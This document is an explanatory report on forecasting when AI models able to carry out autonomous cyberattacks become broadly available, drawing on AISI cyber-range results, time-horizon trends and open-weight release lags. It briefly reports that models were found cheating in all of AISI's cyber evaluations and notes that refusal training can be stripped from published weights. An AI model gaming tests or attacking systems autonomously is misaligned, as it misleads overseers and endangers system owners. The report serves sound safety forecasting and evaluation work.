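# Forecasting when AI models with autonomous cyber capability become broadly available, and revising forecasts when milestones arrive early

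## The milestone and the forecast of its date

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) try to predict when AI systems will reach milestones, meaning important things that no system can yet do. One such milestone is a model that can attack computer systems without human help. On 7 April 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and mostly without human steering. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to a group of large technology firms and foundations, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before others had similar tools. It expected such capabilities to spread soon. Less than six months later, on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer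 and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similar models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai). Whether that was early depends on which event people had forecast and how much uncertainty their forecasts allowed for.

### Models and who controls them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Its generality matters for forecasting because general progress may also bring cyber skill. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic, report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that nobody explicitly trained the model to attack software, and that the skill came from broader gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, another developer could reach the same point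 unintentionally by catching up on programming. Z.ai instead trained GLM-5.3 directly on cyber tasks, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Because the best models keep improving, a model that matches Mythos Preview a year later may be well behind them, but it will still have the ability that worried people in April 2026. A forecast of spread is therefore about when a fixed level of ability becomes widely available after it first appears at the frontier.

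A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model through a service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested the cyber skills of frontier models since 2023, describes the consequences of publishing weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, run classifiers (automatic filters that block dangerous requests or answers), ban users, fix safeguards that someone has bypassed, and withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights permanently loses most of these controls, because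 people can run copies on private machines that the developer can't monitor. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but a user who has the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI also lists benefits of open weights, including private hosting, low cost and safety research that needs access to the weights.

### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone might be able to misuse. Carlini and colleagues call it only a potential weakness, and whoever finds one still has much of the work of an attack to do. A proof of concept shows that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it. An exploit uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow, such as running the attacker's own program on someone else's machine. A whole attack takes many such steps, often across several machines, until the attacker controls a network.

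A model can reach one of these stages before the next. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, gave several models a set of known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only the more recent ones made progress towards an exploit. The strongest models of February 2026 could barely build one even in simulations with most defences switched off. Mythos Preview is more capable but has a similar gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard to turn into a working exploit. It also found a flaw in a program that separates a cloud service's customers from one another, but it tried and failed to build an exploit for it.

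An exploit is only one part of an attack. Much testing of AI models uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI points out in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that even the expert-level challenges measure skills in isolation. It therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step range that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. However, the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

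"Autonomous cyber capability", a model's ability to plan and carry out a multi-step attack on a computer system without human help, can thus mean more or less depending on the target. Fasano and colleagues claim that GLM-5.3 builds complete exploits by itself. AISI's finding about Mythos Preview concerns a whole attack on a weakly defended target. In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, Ee, Rosen and colleagues use a much stricter definition, which covers only systems that run entire campaigns without meaningful human direction, about as well as today's top criminal hacking groups or state-affiliated attackers. A forecaster could count the milestone as reached in April 2026 based on AISI's range, but not yet reached under Ee and colleagues' definition.

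### Capability and access

Even with the ability defined, there are two events to date. First some model has the capability, and then people whom nobody has vetted can use a model that has it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about AI with broadly human-level abilities, makes the same separation: a system may reach the threshold inside the organisation that built it and stay out of general use for some time, for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. For Mythos Preview the reason was Anthropic's own judgement of the danger. As a sum:

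date of broad availability = date of first capability + delay before unvetted access

The two terms on the right require different evidence. The date of first capability depends on how fast the best models improve. The delay depends on how soon other developers catch up and what they then do with their models, and it ends when any developer's model with the capability reaches unvetted users. Errors in the two terms can cancel. A forecaster who predicts the first capability six months too late and a delay six months too short will still get the date of broad availability right.

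Once the capability has appeared, its date is known and only the delay before broad availability remains uncertain. Anyone who forecast broad availability in 2025 had to estimate both the date and the delay. Cheng and colleagues had only the delay to estimate when they wrote on 22 May 2026 that they expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to be widely available in 6 to 12 months.

Access itself comes in degrees:

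| Degree of access | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | Organisations and professionals the developer has checked | The choice of users, monitoring, withdrawal |
| The public, behind safeguards | Anyone with an account | Monitoring, filters, bans, withdrawal |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Nothing that reaches copies already on private machines |

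Project Glasswing belongs in the top row, and on 6 October 2026 Anthropic divided that kind of access further, into three tiers for which security professionals can apply. "Broad availability" means access by people the developer has not vetted, so it covers both of the lower rows, and a date for it is ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies whether safeguards are in place. Protection within the middle row also varies with the quality of the filter. A good filter lets the public use the model without getting at its ability to attack, but if the filter is poor, an account is nearly as useful to an attacker as the weights. A model can also move between rows. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and held the weights back for what Axios reported as a planned two weeks.

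### A forecast is a spread of dates

A full forecast of an event's date is a probability distribution that gives, for each month, the probability that the event will have happened by then. Forecasters usually report a few points of this distribution, such as the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile. These are the dates by which they think the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened.

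Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by month 6, 50% by month 12 and 90% by month 30, counting from the day of the forecast. There is then an 80% chance that it arrives between month 6 and month 30, a 10% chance that it arrives earlier, and a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. The range is lopsided, with 6 months between the 10th percentile and the median and 18 months between the median and the 90th. This shape is natural for a date forecast, because a future milestone cannot arrive before today but has no latest possible date.

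Suppose the milestone arrives at month 7, five months before the median but still inside the stated range, near its early end. Linear interpolation between the 10% at month 6 and the 50% at month 12 gives a probability of about 17%, or one in six, that it arrives by month 7. A well-calibrated forecaster should see an event come this early in about one forecast out of six, so one such case is weak evidence against the forecast. Arrival before the median is weaker evidence still, since half of all events should arrive that early. Arrival at month 3 would be stronger evidence, because the forecaster had put less than 10% on anything so soon.

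The same figures also give the probability that the event has not yet happened, which is 90% at month 6, 50% at month 12 and 10% at month 30. This probability is what a forecaster needs while the wait goes on. If month 12 passes and the milestone has not come, half of the original probability has gone, and the forecaster has to scale up the rest:

P(not by month 30, given not by month 12) = 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20

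So the chance of waiting beyond month 30 has doubled, and the median has moved from month 12 to about month 23, again assuming a straight line between the known points. Both changes come only from learning that the event has not yet occurred.

All of this assumes agreement about which event is being forecast. Suppose a developer shows the capability to vetted partners at month 7, and a competitor publishes the weights of an equally able model at month 14. The milestone came five months before the median if the forecast was about first capability, but two months after it if the forecast was about downloadable weights. Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether and when a forecast event has happened. Many published forecasts lack these rules, and many also lack probabilities. Cheng and colleagues attached no probabilities to their estimate of 6 to 12 months, so a reader cannot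 tell how surprised they would have been if the milestone had arrived in month 5 or month 15.

### Time to prepare

The date matters because it determines how long defenders have to prepare. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before others get the same capability without the same safeguards. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls such a period an "adaptation buffer". The host of the Cognitive Revolution episode *Helen Toner* explained that the buffer opens when someone first demonstrates a capability, typically at high cost. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that using these buffers well is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to keep the capability out of the wrong hands. A commentary in Lawfare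 calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has one at home. On either view, the main thing to estimate is how long the buffer will last.

A window of a given length is more useful the faster people can repair software. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days (90 plus 45) between reporting a flaw to maintainers and making it public. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the full period runs to 20 August, which is most of the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the September post about GLM-5.3. By then the partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues,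 but finding a flaw protects users only after someone writes a patch and they install it.

The window is also longer for some groups than for others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, distinguishes the time sophisticated attackers need to find an adequate substitute for a restricted model from the time and money different kinds of defenders need to obtain one they can lawfully use. A model may be available to a small organisation in principle but unusable in practice. Restriction could therefore delay a hospital's two-person IT department for longer than it delays a well-funded attacker, and a forecast with a single date for "availability" would miss this difference.

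Planning around the median is also riskier for a defender than it may seem. In the worked example, a repair programme that takes 12 months has an even chance of finishing too late. One that takes 9 months still has about a 30% chance, by the same linear interpolation. To reduce the risk to 10%, the defender must finish by month 6.

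## Extrapolating when a frontier model first has the capability

The date of first capability is the easier of the two parts of a broad-availability forecast to estimate, because testers have run the same attack tasks on successive generations of models. Forecasters express the results in human working time, fit a growth rate, and extend it to the task length they care about to get a date. This method had produced a usable trend for cyber skills by late 2025, but within half a year two models were well above it.

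### From test scores to a date

The unit is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. To measure it, testers collect tasks of very different lengths and give each a duration, if possible by timing experts who do it. They run the model on every task, usually several times, and record how often it succeeds. Models mostly fail more often as tasks get longer, so the testers fit a smooth falling curve, typically a logistic one:

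P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b determines how steeply the success rate falls near h as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter. With b = 1 it is a quarter of h, so a model that completes two-hour tasks half the time completes half-hour tasks 80% of the time. If b is the same for every model, the two horizons grow at the same rate.

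The curve gives one number per model. Forecasters plot these numbers against the models' release dates, keep the models that were the best of their time, and fit an exponential, which is a straight line once the vertical axis is logarithmic. Its slope gives the doubling time, the time in which the horizon doubles, and the date follows:

months to a threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ present horizon)

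Because the formula uses the logarithm of the threshold, the forecast is not very sensitive to the threshold chosen. Doubling the required task length adds only one doubling time to the wait. For example, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete AISI's 32-step cyber range, while AISI's later publications give about 20. The difference is about half a doubling, or about ten weeks at a doubling time of 4.7 months. An error in the doubling time itself matters more because it changes the whole wait in proportion.

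### AISI's doubling times

The main cyber series comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). It uses AISI's "narrow suite" of self-contained tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking into a web application. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Each model gets at most 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task. Under these conditions, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

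In November 2025 AISI estimated that the 50% and 80% horizons were both doubling every 8 months. The British government published the figure that December in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI's estimate for the 80% horizon was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer). No single model explains this result, because AISI left each one out in turn and still got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check would not detect errors that affect all the models at once, such as wrong human times for the long tasks.

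The British government described this figure less precisely when it wrote to business leaders about AI cyber threats in April 2026. Its letter cited AISI for "frontier model capabilities" that double every 4 months, down from 8, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. AISI had measured the length of tasks in one suite, and capability in general has no unit in which it could double. To work out a date from the government's sentence, a reader would also need to know the horizon at the time and the length of task that mattered.

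The nearest comparison is with METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software engineering tasks. AISI calculates from METR's results that the 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. Both figures are close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months, which makes it unlikely that the speed-up comes from something peculiar to AISI's cyber tasks. The agreement is weaker support for the method, because both organisations convert success rates into human time in much the same way and test many of the same models.

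*Think Fast* (2026) estimates a much slower rate for models that have to answer without any written reasoning. Their time horizons double every 246 to 387 days depending on the field, or about 8 to 13 months. Adding tasks that a model works through in several rounds gave an overall doubling time of 319 days, with an uncertainty interval from 155 to 612. The lower end of that interval is close to AISI's rate, so the two results do not strictly conflict. Still, they suggest that much of the recent growth came from models making better use of long written reasoning, and a forecaster who extends the fast trend assumes that this source of growth will last.

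### From 16 minutes to 8 hours

Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes can serve as the present horizon, and 8 hours, a full working day for an expert, as the threshold:

log2(480 ÷ 16) = log2(30) ≈ 4.9 doublings

At 8 months per doubling, that takes about 39 months from September 2025, which puts the milestone at the end of 2028. At 4.7 months per doubling, it takes about 23 months, which puts the milestone in August 2027.

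Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, a little over 6 months after it released Sonnet 4.5. AISI estimates six of its tasks at more than 8 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt under the token cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI also tested that April, solved five on every attempt, and the sixth once AISI lifted the cap. Taken at face value, the increase since Sonnet 4.5 is 4.9 doublings in 6 months, or one every five to six weeks.

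That rate is not a sound basis for extrapolation, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its time and so the growth is measured from too low a starting point. The best model of September 2025 would have needed an 80% horizon of about 3 hours for the 4.7-month trend to have held, and more than 4.5 hours, some 17 times that of Sonnet 4.5, for the 8-month trend. A better starting point would therefore reduce the surprise, but probably not remove it. AISI avoids this problem by fitting its own curve only to the most capable models at each date, and both new models were still well above that curve.

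The count is also uncertain at its upper end. A model with a true success rate of exactly 80% on such tasks would solve all six about a quarter of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26), so solving all six is compatible with an 80% horizon of 8 hours or a much longer one. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and AISI has only a few human timings for the six long tasks. The suite can still show that a model has passed 8 hours, which is enough for the worked example, but it can't show by how much. Forecasters therefore lack a reliable current horizon to put into the formula for the next threshold.

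A steeper curve would not have made the forecast accurate. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, the forecast wait at the faster rate would have fallen from 23 months to 19. *Think Fast* also reports that an exponential fits its data better than a hyperbolic curve, which would approach infinity at a fixed date. A forecaster in early 2026 could have chosen the right curve and still missed the date by more than a year.

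### Whole attacks on simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges are a closer test of a whole attack than the narrow suite, where even the longest tasks are single problems. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and simulates a company's network, while "Cooling Tower" has 7 steps and simulates an industrial control system. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run, with a larger token budget, reached step 22. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged fewer than two steps.

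Drawing a straight line through those averages gives a poor forecast. At a rate of 8 steps per 18 months, the average run would have reached the last step in 2030. But in April 2026, two months after the newest model in the study, Mythos Preview finished the range in some of its runs, with a budget of 100 million tokens. The larger budget explains part of the difference, and the uneven difficulty of the steps explains another part. Several easy steps may follow a hard one, so the count can stay flat for a year and then jump once a model gets past the hard step.

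Mythos Preview's results also changed while its name stayed the same. AISI first tested an early checkpoint, a copy that the developer saves during training. It did not complete Cooling Tower. It averaged about 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, roughly level with GPT-5.5, according to the AISI chart in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which finished both ranges. A forecaster who settled a bet on Cooling Tower using AISI's first evaluation would have recorded "not yet", although Anthropic's partners already had the stronger version by 7 April. By July the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps on The Last Ones, according to a joint British and American assessment that *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes, which left little room for scores on that range to differ.

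AISI had meanwhile spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated firm that does sensitive commercial research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and automated protection on its computers. AISI did not deliberately build in a way to break through. Without hints, the model has to recover the research network administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can reuse). AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had done so.

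The first GPT-5.5 result below comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Completed runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | Digital Watch |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May 2026 report | 3 of 10 | AISI |
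| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Strongest closed models, July 2026 | 6 or 7 of 10 | *Sovereign by necessity?* |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Help Net Security |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Mathur |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Mathur |

With ten runs per model, even six completions against three is weak evidence that one model is the better attacker. But the change on Zero Energy is far too large to be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol dates from July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra from September, so the success rate on the range went from zero to 100% in about two months. Irregular, a company that tests the attack skills of AI models, found a large but less extreme change between the same two models. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model solved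 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, and the older one solved 34.

Zero Energy was also easier than AISI had intended. A router error let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine, though without passwords. According to Mathur, AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". Help Net Security lists further limits: OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team watched the network, one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was off for technical reasons, and the network had no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations. The result therefore does not show that the models could break into a well-run company from the internet. AISI's forecast still failed, because it was about AISI's own range, but the router error weakens that conclusion somewhat, since AISI was predicting how long the network it thought it had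 built would resist attack.

In May, AISI left open whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. In its December statement, which AFP reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking" and found no evidence that it would slow. AISI had already raised its forecasts repeatedly that year, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The later results make an isolated break less likely, but they don't provide a new doubling time, because a growth rate can't be calculated from a single range that models either solve or fail to solve.

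### Whether Mythos Preview was ahead of trend

People have used several series, including AISI's, to judge whether Mythos Preview came early. The most thorough attempt is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and fitted a straight line to the leading scores since early 2025. That line would have reached Mythos Preview's score about 7 months after the model's actual date, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the line, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

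Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits for flaws that someone else has found. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from a few of the harder benchmarks, including AISI's ranges, so Epoch AI's result does not independently confirm AISI's. Some observers saw no lead over GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results from the early checkpoint, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

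Epoch AI has weaker evidence on finding flaws. Compared with the 2025 baseline, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered Glasswing partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a much-audited program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on the code. A fairer comparison would give an older model and Mythos Preview the same code and budget, and count the flaws each finds.

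In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June, Meserole (2026) argues that the cyber skills of the new models follow a long-standing trend and should have surprised nobody. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose six member firms include Anthropic and OpenAI. His main evidence is a forecast from early 2025 for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software projects. Researchers predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos Preview, which Meserole calls only slightly above the projection.

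The numbers are compatible with a bigger jump than he allows. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, the failure rate is more informative than the success rate. The forecast implied that the best model would fail 13% of the tasks. Mythos Preview failed 7%, about half as many, and the models just before it had failed about 20%. The test also measures how well models repair software, not how well they attack it, so at most it could show that general programming skill was near its trend.

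Meserole also cites counts of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. An AI agent found one in the database program SQLite in the summer of 2024, a Berkeley team found 15 in various projects in the spring of 2025, and Google reported about 20 that August. These counts come from different teams with different budgets, so they can't be used to fit a rate. They do show that AI models were finding real flaws well before Mythos Preview, and Meserole and Epoch AI largely agree on this skill.

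In a third comparison, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, says that Mythos Preview is near the trend on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, which pools tests from many fields. If so, the model's general capabilities may have arrived on schedule while its cyber capabilities arrived early. A single index of all skills would average out a lead in one of them.

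Exploit-building and complete attacks on cyber ranges are the closest measures of autonomous cyber capability, and Mythos Preview was early on both. The size of its lead is much less certain. Epoch AI's interval runs from about three months to more than a year, and the worked example above exaggerates the lead because its starting point is low.

### Token budgets, defences and start dates

All of these trends depend on how much work the testers let a model do. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap to compare old and new models, and because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them. But AISI finds that recent models benefit more from larger token budgets than older ones do, so a fixed cap hides part of their progress. In a later post, AISI reported that raising the caps also changes how fast the frontier appears to move.

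An attacker has little reason to stay within a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At the same average price, 2.5 million tokens would cost less than $6. A trend measured under that cap is useful for comparing models, but it tends to overestimate how long an attacker who pays for more tokens would have to wait for the capability.

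Some faults in the tests have the opposite effect and can inflate scores. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so part of a high score may come from tricks that would be useless against a real target. A public benchmark's problems may also have been in a model's training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the tests behind Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company then built an internal version covering June to August 2026 because it was worried about this. Even if a perfect score is genuine, it gives no basis for extrapolation because the test can't measure further improvement.

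The choice of target network can move the date more than any of these. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses test networks with more of the features of real ones, including dead ends and, in some cases, decoy machines and defensive software. It tests breaking in through a web application separately from spreading through the network afterwards. GPT-5.5, which could finish The Last Ones, solved only 16.1% of the break-in tasks and 31.7% of the spreading tasks. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. The models overlooked hidden entry points and set off decoys, though they also altered their attacks to get past some defences. The budgets and scoring differed from AISI's, so part of the gap in results may come from the method. Even so, a forecaster in mid-2026 could say the milestone had been reached on an undefended network but was still distant on a realistic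 one, where there were too few past results to extrapolate from.

The last choice is the trend's start date. AISI measures its faster rate from late 2024, and Epoch AI starts its line in early 2025. Irregular's private tests suggest the pace changed again after that. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the success rate on the hardest tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025, then rose to about 60% by late autumn. On the public benchmark Cybench, scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with most of the gain in the second half of 2025. Irregular averaged across several models and improved the software around them during the testing period, so the jump was not entirely due to the models. But the jump came months before Mythos Preview, so a line fitted only to results from mid-2025 onwards would have been steeper, and Mythos Preview would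 have exceeded it by less.

A forecast can change with the start date of the data used to fit the trend. Suppose a horizon doubles every 8 months for 16 months and then every 4 months for a year. It doubles five times in 28 months, or once every 5.6 months on average. At that average rate, the 4.9 doublings in the worked example would take 27 months, but at the last year's rate they would take 20. The shorter period is the better guide if the change of pace is real and lasts, but it leaves fewer models to fit, so a single unusual release can shift the forecast date by months.

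## Estimating the delay before others have access

Once a frontier model has autonomous cyber capability, people whom no developer has vetted can get it in two ways. A developer can open a capable closed model to the public, or an open-weight model can catch up. Whichever happens first sets the date:

date of broad availability = the earlier of [public release of a capable closed model] and [date of first capability + open-weight lag]

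A forecaster who considers only one of these routes will tend to predict too late a date. Suppose that in April 2026 someone gave a 30% chance that a developer would release a model as capable as Mythos Preview to the public within six months, and a 40% chance that an open-weight model would match it in that time. If the two events are independent, the chance that neither happens is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the chance of broad availability within six months is 58%. If the same causes drive both events, the combined chance is lower, though never below 40%. For example, an alarming attack might lead both American and Chinese developers to hold back their models.

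*Who Does Withholding Delay?* applies the same reasoning to a longer list of channels, including theft, leaks, access bought through intermediaries, and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). If each channel has a constant chance of opening in any month, the monthly chances can be added together. With two channels that would each take a year on average, the first opens after six months on average. The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, so it leaves out shared shocks like the one above.

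### The releases of 2026

Between April and September, developers gave access to models at or near this level in several different ways:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Vetted partners |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The public, behind safeguards |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public, behind safeguards, with a suspension of about 18 days soon afterwards |
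| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted organisations |
| 14 August | GLM-5.3 | Selected partners |
| Late August | GLM-5.3 | Anyone with enough computing power |
| From 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | First selected organisations, then the public, with advanced cyber requests refused |

CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* describes Mythos 5 as a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. So two months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public, it sold the public a successor and relied on filters to block the dangerous capabilities. A forecaster who counts access behind safeguards as broad availability would date it to June at the latest, and arguably to April, since GPT-5.5 also finished AISI's range in some runs. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) took the stricter view, describing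 this level of capability as still gated by Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programmes for security work and by the restrictions on their public models.

These dates are much harder to extrapolate than test scores because each one depends on a decision that a few people made for their own reasons. The clearest case is the suspension of Fable 5, which no trend in earlier release dates could have predicted. Anthropic suspended the model worldwide after the US government decided to block foreign access to it, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*.

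Access can also widen without a new release. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its specialised security model, more capable and more permissive. And a developer may copy its competitors' caution. When Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. One case is too few to predict whether there will be another delay or how long it would last. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary hold with the lasting registration rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their models with the strongest attack skills.

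Government policy is another unknown. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk did not yet cover open models. In August, Axios wrote that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate them. Forecasters have to judge how likely such decisions are, using what they know of each developer's policy, competitors and government.

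Many forecasts also overlook that a developer can withdraw access to a closed model after its capabilities have been demonstrated, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. Resolution criteria for a public release therefore need to specify how long access must last to count, unless the model's weights are published.

### How testers measure the open-weight lag

Testers measure the lag by running an open-weight model and a series of older closed models on the same tasks. The lag is the time between the release of the closed model with the closest score and the release of the open one. AISI did this in July 2026 for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, and for V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It used 70 tasks from its narrow suite and gave each model five attempts per task.

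GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and twenty times the token budget, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

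The open models did less well on whole attacks. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. This result set the upper end of AISI's published estimate of 4 to 7 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best cyber models even when it was new. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on whole attacks, so AISI's estimate describes the best open-weight model of the time rather than open-weight models in general.

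AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it loses track over a long sequence of steps. The range results are still more relevant to a forecast of autonomous cyber capability. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

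The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which again gives a lag of four months. GLM-5.2's general ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so the model was nearer the frontier in cyber skills than in general ability.

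CAISI combines many tests into one scale. From each model's successes and failures on tasks of different difficulty, it estimates a single ability score, much as an exam board might compare pupils who sat different papers. On this scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task:

odds for model A ÷ odds for model B = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If a model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, its odds of solving each one are 1 to 1. A model that scores 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves about 91% of them. CAISI draws a trend line through the scores of the leading American models. The horizontal distance from an open model's score to that line is its lag in months.

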